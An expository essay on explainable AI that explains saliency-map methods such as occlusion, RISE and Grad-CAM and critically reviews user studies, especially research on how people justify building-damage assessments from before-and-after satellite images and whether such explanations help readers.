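# Human explanations as a model for explainable AI

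## What machine explanations show, and why people's explanations are proposed as a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable reasons for an AI system's outputs. These reasons are most needed for neural networks, which learn very large sets of numerical weights from examples and contain no list of rules that a person could read. For images, the most common approach is feature attribution, a family of methods that score each part of an input by how much it influenced the output. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over the image. Some researchers think XAI should start instead from how people justify their judgements to each other. They study these justifications and propose them as the model for machine explanations.

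*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a user study of a tool that recognises genetic syndromes from facial photographs, includes both a machine explanation and a human one for the same photograph. The tool correctly labelled the photograph as Noonan syndrome, and its saliency map emphasised the region around the eyes. A medical expert on the research team explained in words that the eyes slant downwards, a classic sign of the syndrome.

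The map shows where the evidence is, and the expert's sentence adds what it is (the angle of the eyes, not their colour or spacing) and why it counts. Most people would see only a pair of highlighted eyes in the map, but a geneticist can supply the rest herself. That may be why users who saw the tool's explanations improved more on this photograph than users who saw only its verdict, though the researchers chose the photograph because the two groups differed so much on it. Unlike the map, however, the sentence comes from the expert's knowledge of medicine rather than the network's computation, so it may be wrong about which feature of the eyes the network responded to.

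### How a saliency map is made

One way to find out which part of a picture matters is to cover it up. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cow in a field a probability of 0.90 for "cow". Divide the photograph into four regions, cover each in turn with a grey patch, run the classifier again and write down the fall. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Region hidden | Probability of "cow" | Fall from 0.90 |
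|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Body | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Sky | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Colouring the regions by the values in the last column produces a saliency map with four very large pixels. Even this coarse map shows that the grass counts for more than the animal's body, so the classifier recognises cows partly by their surroundings.

Covering one region at a time, a procedure known as occlusion, goes wrong when the evidence is redundant. Suppose instead that either the head or the body alone is enough to hold the probability at 0.90, and that it drops to 0.10 only when both disappear. No single patch then produces any fall and the map comes out blank, although the animal is all that matters. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide regions in random combinations, which gets round the problem. They multiply the image I by a random mask M that keeps some pixels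 and blacks out the rest, and record the model's score f for the class in question. The importance of a pixel λ is the average score over all the masks that leave that pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Nobody can run every possible mask, so the method draws N of them and adds them up, weighting each by the score it earned:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

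The term E[M] corrects for how often a pixel stays visible. In the redundant cow example, if each region is visible half the time, the head and body each score 0.90, and the grass and sky each score 0.70. The grass scores this high because when it is visible, there is still a three-in-four chance that the head or body is visible too (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10). The animal now correctly stands out, but the irrelevant sky still scores well above zero, so only the differences within a RISE map are informative.

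Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a coarse grid, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Masking pixels individually would require far more samples, and such small changes can cause large, unwarranted swings in a network's score.

RISE needs nothing but the model's inputs and outputs. The other main approach goes inside the network and uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if some internal quantity rose slightly. Its best-known form is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. Such a network passes an image through layers of learned detectors, and each detector yields a feature map, a coarse grid recording how strongly it responded at each place. (In the last convolutional layer of VGG, a standard network of the time, the grid is 14 by 14.) Take the network's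 score y for a class, compute its gradient with respect to every cell of feature map Aₖ, and average over the Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

The number αₖ is the weight of detector k for that class. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets anything negative to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

A detector whose activity raises the score for "cow" gets a large weight, and the map highlights the places where it responded. Negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture, so the method drops them. The method needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, which takes much less computation than running a large set of masked images. However, the map is blurry, and the method requires access to the network's internals.

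Two other methods appear often in this literature. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variants of one input. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input's features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. Their saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the network's training pictures contained few black sheep. That is a good explanation of the error, but it came from the researchers, since the map showed only the location. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, notes that saliency maps show where a model finds its evidence but not how it uses that evidence. The maps also don't specify which question they answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*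 (2025) points out that highlighted fur may explain why a model classifies a picture as a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but not why it classifies it as a dog rather than a cat.

### The argument for starting from people

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2017; journal version 2019) is the standard statement of the case for starting from how people explain things. Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. He argued that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a lay user. Philosophers and psychologists had studied human explanation for decades, but almost nobody building explainable systems cited them. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from those fields and drew out four findings.

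People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. Explanations are also selective, since an event may have endlessly many causes and people pick one or two. People prefer to cite causes over statistics, because "most things like this turn out that way" rarely satisfies anyone unless a cause explains the generalisation. Explanations are also social, because speakers fit them to what the listener already seems to believe.

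Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. Miller's table of features also lists differences in wings and in the number and type of eyes, but one difference is enough to answer the question. When the user then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, the program refers to its training data rather than the picture. A saliency map for "spider" would be the same for both questions.

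He sharply distinguishes finding the causes of an output from explaining it. Someone who shows a user the causes of a decision has performed what he calls causal attribution, and the user must still build an explanation from it. By this standard, the formulas in the last few pages provide only causal attribution, which he thinks is often the easier half of the job.

Miller argues that machines should explain themselves as people do because people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This seems plausible, but he also describes people's selection of causes as biased, and a machine that selects causes the same way may copy the bias. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) provides some direct evidence against applying findings about human explanation to machines without adjustment.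 In the study, lay people read six styles of written explanation for automated decisions such as a refused loan. They did not in general prefer the contrastive styles or understand them best, and the value of each style varied with the person and the situation. The participants were rating imagined scenarios, so the result concerns what people like and doesn't establish what would help them make a decision.

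Miller suggests that a system should have a second, simpler model of its decision-making, used only for explanations, and he accepts that this model may merely approximate the real one. An explanation could therefore meet all four of his standards and still be wrong about how the system made its decision.

### Do saliency maps help the people who use them?

Early tests of Grad-CAM were encouraging. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of maps from two networks that had given the same correct answers, and the workers tended to judge the more accurate network more reliable. That study did not test whether people make better decisions with a network's help, and a randomised experiment on that question had less encouraging results.

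Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some guessed without help. Others saw the prediction of a network about as good at the task as people are. Three further groups saw the same prediction with a saliency map, and only the quality of the map varied between them. One group got real maps, made with integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one. Another got maps from a different network, which the researchers had trained on doctored photographs whose backgrounds revealed the person's age. The last group got random blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to the face or to any network.

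Participants guessing alone were off by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the model's prediction reduced the error to 8.4 years. The error was 8.0 years when the real map was added, 8.5 with the misleading map and 8.7 with the random one, none significantly different from the prediction alone. A group that saw no map but was introduced to the model as a fallible teammate called Pat also averaged 8.0.

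Chu and colleagues also measured the distance between a participant's guess and the model's prediction, which they call trust. A better word is reliance, meaning how far a person's decisions follow the AI's advice. Over-reliance means following that advice when it is wrong. Bad maps should have reduced reliance, since they suggested that the model was using the background of the image, but they did not reduce it significantly. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year between groups, so it would probably have detected a large benefit from the maps but could have missed a gain of a few months. The participants had also received only a short guide to reading the maps.

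Later work has added detail, but the results are not much more encouraging. In Müller's review, 47 studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 55% of them, some null result in 70% and some disadvantage in 30%. A single study can count in all three categories, so these figures show how mixed the findings are but reveal little about the size of any effect. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bug or a bias in the model. When people had to classify the image themselves, benefits were rarer and mostly limited to cases where the AI was right. A map could also lead them to repeat the AI's mistake when it was wrong.

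Doctors show much the same pattern. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) rate a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans among the most reliable they reviewed. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided and 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The review's overall tally looks more favorable, with 23 of 34 studies reporting a positive effect on decisions, but it counts this study among the 23. When a study compares doctors who have both an AI's prediction and a map with doctors who have neither, the map is credited with any improvement that came from the prediction.

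Replacing heat maps with written explanations does not reliably solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and found that they increased reliance on the AI but not accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but the explanation that followed increased only their confidence. But in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 lay people sorted written radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. One possible reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a text against the text. Müller cites an earlier suggestion that explanations help only to the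 extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A heat map's patch of colour on a face gives people very little to verify.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Participants in Chu and colleagues' study also found the random maps fairly reasonable. Asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, they rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 and the real ones 5.37.

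An explanation's plausibility is how convincing or natural it seems to people. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. The random maps were fairly plausible but not at all faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the opposite case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it did well on further pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM showed it relying on faces and hairstyles. A hairstyle is an absurd reason to call someone a nurse, but the explanation apparently described the network correctly. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and when the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. If the system had instead given a fluent explanation about scrubs and stethoscopes,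 people would probably have accepted it and not looked for the stereotype.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility because there is no known correct explanation to compare a map with. Petsiuk and colleagues propose a deletion test, which removes pixels in the order of importance the map assigns them and measures how quickly the model's probability falls. A fast drop suggests that the map found the pixels that mattered. The test can mislead, however, because images with missing pixels are unusual. They note that in the reverse test, which adds pixels to a blank canvas, an oval patch can make a classifier report a balloon. Selvaraju and colleagues instead compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ordered the regions identically. That was higher than the older methods they tried, but still low for two procedures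 that are supposed to reveal the same thing. The low correlation is a reason not to treat a map as faithful merely because software computed it from the model.

### Template, training data, yardstick

Researchers put human explanations to three different uses, and the gap between faithful and plausible matters differently in each.

In Miller's programme, people's explanations are a template for what a machine's explanation should contain. A designer observes that people name a feature and contrast it with an alternative, then builds a system whose explanations do the same. The feature and the alternative can still come from the model, and whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the designer has the system select them.

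Human explanations can also serve as training data. Researchers collect the regions that people highlight or the sentences they write, and train a model to produce similar ones. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this takes tedious labelling and does not yield high-fidelity explanations. For example, a model trained on thousands of sentences like the expert's about slanting eyes in the Noonan photograph would become good at producing the sentences an expert would write. But nothing in that training would tie those sentences to the computation of the network that made the diagnosis.

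Finally, human explanations serve as the correct answers against which researchers score a machine's. In a simple version, the pointing game, a saliency map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box that a person drew around the object. In a modified form of the game, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% against 60.30% for a rival method. The score rewards localization, or marking where in an image the evidence lies, but it is based on the assumption that the evidence lies where a person would put it. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If a network recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map will highlight the road and score worse for it. Scoring maps by their resemblance to where people look carries the same risk. A poor score can mean either a poor map or a good map of a network that does not classify as people do, and researchers cannot tell which from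 the score alone.

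## How sixty people justified their damage assessments from satellite images

*Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (Shin, Holstein and colleagues, 2021) studied how people explain their assessments of building damage from satellite images, which relief agencies have to make after every major disaster. Sixty people assessed pairs of images and explained their assessments, and the researchers sorted the explanations into six strategies. *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (Morrison, Shin and colleagues, 2023) later reported the full study, along with a second experiment that tested the explanations on other people.

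The images came from *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset built for training damage-assessment software. It covers 19 disasters and pairs images of each place before and after the disaster. Each building has one of four labels: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. Because the same scale covers fires, storms, earthquakes and floods, its criteria are broad, and some concern the building's surroundings instead of the building. For example, water standing around a house counts as damage even if the house looks untouched.

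### The task

The participants were crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific, who each received $6.50. They trained on 27 image pairs with the damage criteria available, and had to label each small group of pairs correctly before moving on. The system could show them where to look in the first 18 pairs, but they had to find the damage themselves in the last nine. Training took 13 minutes on average.

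Each participant then assessed ten new pairs of images: four from hurricanes, three from floods, two from wildfires and one from an earthquake. The two images appeared side by side, and participants could zoom in, draw shapes on either one, attach a note to each shape and write an overall explanation. A "mirror" option copied anything they drew on one image to the same place on the other. The researchers told participants that others in the study would see their explanations, and that the goal was to "convince the other participants that your judgment of damage is correct". The quarter of participants who assessed the damage most accurately received a $1 bonus, which did not depend on how well they explained their assessments.

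Sixty people each assessed ten image pairs, and 77 of the 600 assessments came without an explanation. Two of the researchers labelled the rest with every strategy that applied. Shin and colleagues counted 929 labels, an average of 1.55 across all 600 assessments. Agreement between the two researchers was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

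### The six strategies

Morrison and colleagues give a separate tally for each coder, and the totals differ slightly from the earlier 929. The counts below refer to labels, not people, and one response could add more than one label to the same row, for instance by comparing both a building and its surroundings.

| Strategy | Example from a participant | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after contrast | "The structure is no longer there" | 510 | 519 |
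| Extent of damage to the building | "Approximately half of the building was collapsed" | 127 | 116 |
| Damage in the wider scene | "All trees have been damaged or destroyed" | 114 | 119 |
| Causal story | "Probably a hurricane came and hit it" | 88 | 57 |
| Affected part of the building | "part of the building is missing" | 65 | 46 |
| Reasons for low confidence | "It's hard to tell due to the shadow" | 37 | 28 |

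Contrast made up more than half of each coder's labels and was the most common strategy for every image pair. About 200 of these labels were for comparisons of a whole building, about 145 for the area around it, and about 80 for some part of it, such as the roof. For the rest, the coders could not tell what the participant was comparing.

Some participants told causal stories that reasoned from cause to damage, and others reasoned from damage to cause. For example, some saw floodwater and inferred that the building was damaged, while others saw a damaged roof and inferred a hurricane. A few described longer chains of events, in which a wildfire passed through and destroyed everything but the outline of the building. The coders' overall agreement was 0.75, but they disagreed most about causal stories. One coder applied that label at least 31 times where the other did not, so it is somewhat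 unclear what counts as a causal story.

The researchers left highlighting an affected part and admitting doubt out of the second experiment because both were so rare that, for some image pairs, they could find no good example. Causal stories stayed in, although the second coder counted only slightly more of them than highlighted parts. Participants often pointed at things, drawing about one and a half marks per image pair. Few responses were labeled as highlighting because the label covered only those that singled out part of a building, and participants usually said something more about what they were pointing at.

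### Comparing two dates

Damage-assessment networks take two images, so software can draw a saliency map for each. *BRIGHT* (2025), which introduces another dataset of disaster images, does roughly this by applying Grad-CAM to a network's two branches and to the layers where they merge. But if both maps highlight the same spot, the reader still has to look at the images to see that a roof is there in one and gone in the other.

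To report the difference itself, a system needs change detection. The classical method, as *MaskSCD* (2026) describes it, subtracts one image from the other and marks the places where the result exceeds a threshold. But a sunnier day or a longer shadow also changes the pixels, so newer networks compare learned features. *UrbanCDNet* (2026), a network for monitoring buildings in Korean cities, combines the plain difference between features with a difference taken after normalising them, and learns how much weight to give each. Suppose two features of a roof have the values (3, 4) in the first image and (6, 8) in the second, only because the light was stronger. The plain difference, (3, 4), looks like a change. If the network first scales each pair to length 1, both become (0.6, 0.8) and the difference disappears. A collapse would probably alter the ratio between the features, so a difference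 would remain after scaling.

Even a real change may not have been caused by the disaster. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, ran existing models on images of İslahiye, a Turkish town struck by earthquakes in February 2023. Snow had brightened the ground on the outskirts, and one model classified 11 of the 38 intact buildings there as damaged. To produce contrasts like the participants', a system would have to find the change, name it and decide whether the disaster caused it.

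These before-and-after contrasts also differ from the contrastive explanations Miller described, because they compare a building with its earlier state rather than one possible answer with another. The study's clearest example of a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense appears under a different strategy, extent of damage. One participant wrote that a building was "not completely destroyed but it has lost the majority of its roof", which explains why the answer is major damage rather than "destroyed". A change detector alone can't provide this explanation, which has to show how the same change supports one label and counts against the other.

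### Parts and proportions

Heat maps most resemble one of the rarest strategies people used, highlighting an affected part. But Grad-CAM's grid in VGG has only one cell for every 16 by 16 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, which is typical of xBD, each cell is 8 metres across, about the width of a small house. Such a map could hardly pick out the missing corner of a roof unless the software first enlarged the building.

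A heatmap is also a poor guide to the extent of damage, because it measures influence on the output rather than area. If one patch of debris determines the output, it might be the only part highlighted on a roof that has entirely collapsed. To estimate how much of a building is damaged, a system must outline the building, mark the damaged area and divide that area by the building's total area. A house of 100 square metres covers 400 pixels at this resolution, so if the roof is missing from 180 of them, the damaged share is 45%.

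The division is easy, but xBD lacks the data needed to learn the step before it. As *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) points out, each building has a single label even when only part of it is damaged. A network can learn from these labels to tell minor damage from major damage without learning to measure either. The labels help even less with another argument a few participants made, that a building should get a milder rating because someone could repair it.

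### Surroundings and causes

Participants who cited damage in the wider scene were using good evidence. In the xBD test images, 80% of buildings have the same damage level as at least three-quarters of their neighbours. Networks also learn this pattern and can rely on it too heavily. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on disasters other than floods by cutting buildings out of one image and pasting them, with their pixels unchanged, onto empty ground in another. The models classified intact buildings pasted among wrecked ones as damaged in 73–87% of cases, and recognised the damage in only 11–23% of cases when a damaged building was pasted among intact ones.

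A heat map can show this habit. In one example, a network classified a destroyed building as intact, and only 1% of the Grad-CAM heat was on the building.

The heat map can't show whether the network was right to use a building's surroundings. Judging a house by its street is a shortcut after an earthquake but correct in a flood, because the damage scale refers to the water around the building. The heat map could look much the same in both cases. A participant who wrote "Flooding has completely surrounded many of these structures" gave a reason that a reader can check against the scale. To do the same, a system would need information about the type of disaster and the rule that connects the water to the label. If it also cited the number of damaged buildings nearby, it would have to assess each of them on its own evidence, or the argument would be circular.

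Guo and colleagues combine an existing model with two others, one of which is given only the building and a narrow rim around it. This reduces the false alarms among wrecked neighbours to 27–44%. They designed the combination to improve accuracy, but a system could also compare the assessment based on the building alone with the one based on the whole scene, and alert the user when the two disagree.

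Heat on floodwater isn't enough to support a causal story. It fits the claim that the flood damaged the house, but it fits equally well if water and the "damaged" label merely tended to appear together in training. Participants supplied the causal link from general knowledge. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, also have plenty of general knowledge, but it can lead them to report things the image doesn't show. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 such models satellite images of intact buildings and changed only one sentence of the request. With no place name, the models reported damage in 7.4% of cases. This rose to 12.6% when the request named the place, which had at some point suffered a disaster, and to 21.6% when it also gave the date of the disaster. Even when shown a plain grey image, the models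 reported damage in 9.2% of responses if given the place and date, compared with 0.8% without them.

Naming the place raised false alarms by 5.6 percentage points when the models were given only the later image, and by 16.9 points when they were given both the before and after images. So if such a model wrote that a hurricane had probably hit a building, that statement might be based more on what the model had learned about the hurricane than on the roof in the picture.

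*DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately avoids unsupported claims about cause. Its dataset contains 1.2 million disaster photographs, mostly with annotations that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote under instructions to describe only what is visible. Many of the annotated phrases have boxes that show which part of the photograph they refer to. An annotation may cite rubble and exposed interiors as evidence of structural damage but leave the exact cause unknown. This is more cautious than what the participants did, and it seems the better default for a machine, at least until the system has some evidence of the cause beyond the damage itself.

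### Doubt

A heat map doesn't show how confident the network is in its assessment. Software usually rescales the colours to make the most influential region the hottest, so an uncertain assessment looks as decisive as a confident one. The network's probability could show its confidence if it is calibrated, meaning that assessments given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Participants who admitted doubt often gave the cause, such as shadows, distortion or buildings that seemed to have gone up since the disaster. The worry about new buildings was reasonable, because Gupta and colleagues report that a few buildings appear only in the later images, mainly in sets that cover a long period, such as the 2019 Midwest floods. Three of the study's ten image pairs came from those floods. Knowing the cause of doubt could help users decide whether to find a sharper image or an earlier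 one, which they couldn't do from a single percentage. To give such reasons, a system would have to detect the shadow or the new construction and then test whether its confidence changes without it.

### From what people said to what machines should say

The participants' explanations received at most 37 labels for doubt across 600 assessments. In DisasterVLG, 98% of the images have a note about what is uncertain. The two projects used different images and explainers, but they also gave different instructions. GPT-5 was asked to list uncertainties, while the participants were asked to convince someone. People trying to convince someone have little reason to mention the weak points in their case. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might have produced a different mix of strategies. The rarity of doubt in their study is therefore a poor reason to leave it out of a machine's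 explanations, particularly when the machine will sometimes be wrong.

The finding that contrast was prominent has a similar weakness. Morrison and colleagues warn that showing the two images side by side made it natural to write about comparisons. They may have raised the count further by treating marks made with the mirror option as a sign of contrast. They use the sentence about flooding surrounding many structures to illustrate both contrast and damage in the wider scene. Its wording doesn't compare two dates, so the comparison is presumably in the accompanying marks. The researchers could therefore have counted a contrast when a participant used the mirror option only to save time.

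I would not put all of it down to the screen, though.

Damage is a difference between two states, and professional analysts also work from paired images, so contrasts would probably still be common with another interface. A study could measure how common by showing the images one at a time, without the mirror option. This form of contrast isn't possible in tasks with only one image, such as recognising a face or an animal, because there is no earlier picture to compare.

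The training shaped the answers too. Participants studied criteria that mention surrounding water and partial roof collapse, and then wrote about these features in their explanations. A relief agency may want this, since colleagues can check an explanation that cites shared criteria. But it makes the study weaker evidence of how people explain their judgments when they haven't been given criteria.

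The explainers were also beginners, and in two of the ten pairs none of them correctly marked the damaged building. The researchers had told them to mark evidence for their verdict, which need not be the building itself, but in some explanations they were probably justifying a judgement about the wrong house. But the relief experts whom Morrison and colleagues consulted look for much the same things, including collapsed roofs and surrounding water. Gupta and colleagues also say that analysts regularly use context such as water, fire and smoke. Experts might therefore use similar strategies, though perhaps in very different proportions.

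For a designer, the list of strategies is more useful than their ranking by frequency. It identifies kinds of information that people offer and heat maps mostly lack, and these would be worth trying in a machine's explanations even if another study ranked them differently. How often people use a strategy is also weak evidence of whether it helps the reader, so the researchers tested that separately.

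Getting a machine to write such explanations is no longer hard. In *From Pixels to Semantics*, Shakya, Hoier and Ahmed (2026) gave multimodal models before-and-after crops of buildings from xBD and asked for a damage level and a reason. They scored the answers by how closely the text matched the image and by grades from a jury of four models, some of which were also being tested. A reason that suits the image can score well on both measures even if it played no part in the model's choice of damage level.

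## The same justifications shown to others as if an AI had written them

A written explanation can match an image closely without helping anyone assess the damage. To test whether the strategies from their first study help, Morrison and colleagues showed 60 new crowdworkers a selection of explanations from that study, presented as if an AI had written them.

This method can test a kind of explanation before anyone has built a system that produces it. If a causal story written by a person doesn't help readers make better decisions, there is little point in training a network to write one. The method cannot test faithfulness, though, because no network made the decisions being explained. The supposed AI's mistakes also came from crowdworkers misreading images, and a real network might fail on different images and in stranger ways.

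### Four scenarios and five stages

The new participants went through the same training as the explainers, and each then assessed four image pairs. The AI gave the right damage level for three pairs. It marked the damaged building in one of these, marked only part of it in another, and missed it altogether in the third. It gave the wrong level for the remaining pair.

The researchers tested causal stories, before-and-after contrasts, the extent of damage to the building and damage in the wider scene. They divided the participants into four groups of 15. Each group saw every strategy once and every scenario once, with the two paired differently for each group.

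Participants saw each image pair in five stages, starting with the images alone. The researchers then added the AI's damage level, then its marks on the image, then a short note on each mark, and finally an overall explanation. At every stage, participants chose a damage level, placed a pin on the damage and rated their confidence.

The main measure was the change in accuracy from the second stage, when people had seen only the AI's damage level, to the last. This separates the effect of the marks and words from that of the damage level.

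### What the explanations changed

When the AI's damage level was wrong, the strategies differed in their effect on accuracy (p = .001, meaning that a difference this large would occur about once in a thousand experiments if strategy had no effect). Accuracy rose among people who read the causal explanation, mainly when the notes appeared. It fell with the other three strategies, as people gave up correct assessments to agree with the AI. One participant switched to the AI's answer and then switched back, saying they disagreed with its reasoning, "but it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct".

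When the level was right but the mark missed the building, causal explanations drew people's pins to the wrong place more than contrast or extent explanations did.

| Causal explanation compared with | Wrong level: accuracy of the level | Right level, wrong place: accuracy of the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after contrast | Causal better, p = .008 | Causal worse, p = .019 |
| Extent of damage | Causal better, p = .035 | Causal worse, p = .019 |
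| Wider scene | Causal better, p = .001 | No significant difference, p = .275 |

Morrison and colleagues also measured over-reliance directly by counting how often people's answers matched the AI's wrong one. Causal explanations reduced over-reliance more than those about contrast (p = .041) or the wider scene (p = .002), but not significantly more than those about extent (p = .140).

When the AI's level was right, strategy made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's assessments. The p-values were .511 when the mark was also right, .089 when it was partly right and .456 when it was wrong. Contrast, which the explainers had used far more than any other strategy, had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in any scenario. With 15 readers per explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its results do not support the idea that the most common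 strategy is the most useful.

The main result also depends on which stage is used as the baseline. If the last stage is compared with the first, when people worked alone, the strategies no longer differ significantly in the wrong-level scenario (p = .67). The AI's damage level could mislead people before they saw any explanation. One participant, told that a building with minor damage was "destroyed", wrote that this "made me reconsider so I looked even harder for a destroyed building".

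A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose nine of 15 people are right on their own, the AI's wrong level reduces that to four, and the causal explanation brings it back to nine. The explanation helps five more people get the answer right, but the group does no better than it did without the AI. The explanation is still useful in a system that will show its verdict anyway, but it would not be a reason to introduce the system.

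When the comparison starts from the first stage, the strategies also differ significantly in cases where everything the AI said was right (p = .005). There was no significant difference from the second stage onwards, so this one must have arisen largely when the damage level appeared, before anyone had read an explanation. The most likely cause is that some images were harder than others.

### One image for each result

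The images are the main weakness of the experiment. It used only one image for each strategy in each scenario, and the image almost always differed between strategies.

| Scenario | Causal | Contrast | Extent | Wider scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right level, right place | Hurricane Florence 22 | Southern California fire 193 | Hurricane Michael 530 | Hurricane Florence 104 |
| Right level, partly right place | Hurricane Florence 22 | Hurricane Michael 530 | Hurricane Florence 22 | Midwest flood 96 |
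| Right level, wrong place | Hurricane Florence 22 | Mexico earthquake 8 | Midwest flood 96 | Hurricane Michael 530 |
| Wrong level | Santa Rosa wildfire 246 | Hurricane Florence 147 | Midwest flood 429 | Midwest flood 76 |

Fifteen people saw each combination, so one different answer would move a result by 6.7 percentage points. The p-values account for that kind of chance, but not for the choice of image or of the one explanation shown with it. The finding that causal explanations mislead people less rests on 15 people reading one person's argument about one wildfire. If that argument was visibly bad, readers would have rejected it whatever strategy it used, and the participant who disagreed with the reasoning may have been reacting to that. Morrison and colleagues describe checking the quality of the written notes only for explanations of correct assessments, so a poor argument for a wrong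 assessment could have got through.

The wildfire image was also easy. In the first study, participants were most accurate on the two wildfire images, where fire had burnt the building to the ground, so a reader who doubted the AI could look again and see the damage. By contrast, the flood image paired with the extent explanation was one of the two hardest in the set, and no explainer had correctly marked the damaged building in it.

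The marks were not comparable either. In the wrong-level scenario, the causal explanation had a mark on the right building, while the wider-scene explanation had one in the wrong place, which a third of its readers accepted. The comparison between these two explanations has the lowest p-value in the results table, but they differed in strategy, image and accuracy of the mark.

The finding about wrong places has similar problems. Most of the pins moved at the third stage, when participants had seen the marks but had not yet read any of the causal explanation. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people who explain causally may draw more persuasive marks. This is possible, but a single convincing mark on the Florence image would have had the same effect. The comparison with contrast is weaker still, because contrast had the Mexican earthquake image, where, as with the Florence image, no explainer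 had marked the building correctly. If the new participants found it equally hard, few of them had placed a correct pin that they could then move to a wrong place.

The researchers also ran 32 overall tests (four outcomes in four scenarios from two starting points), not counting pairwise comparisons. One or two of those would probably fall below .05 by chance. A strict correction would require p to be below about .0016, which the main result just meets but the result about wrong places (p = .01) does not.

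Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the strategies from those of the images, and they recommend testing all four strategies on the same image. They interpret the main result as a sign that people reason better about causes than about other kinds of evidence. The experiment is compatible with that interpretation, but a single silly paragraph about a fire, written by one crowdworker, would have produced much the same result.

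### Well-written arguments for wrong answers

A much larger experiment had already produced a less hopeful result. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI called Marvin suggested answers and stated its confidence, and some participants also saw an explanation. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions), so that nobody could do well just by copying it.

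For the law questions, the researchers shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences. The book did not argue for the wrong options, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each, matching the others in tone and length. As in the satellite experiment, participants read human reasoning presented as an AI's, but here the arguments for wrong answers were about as polished as those for right ones.

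Explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so adding explanations was not significantly better than just showing the AI's confidence (p = .64). The pattern was the same for the beer reviews, which used highlighted words instead of arguments. People were 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when software also highlighted the words behind the answer. Better highlights, chosen by hand, did not significantly improve accuracy either.

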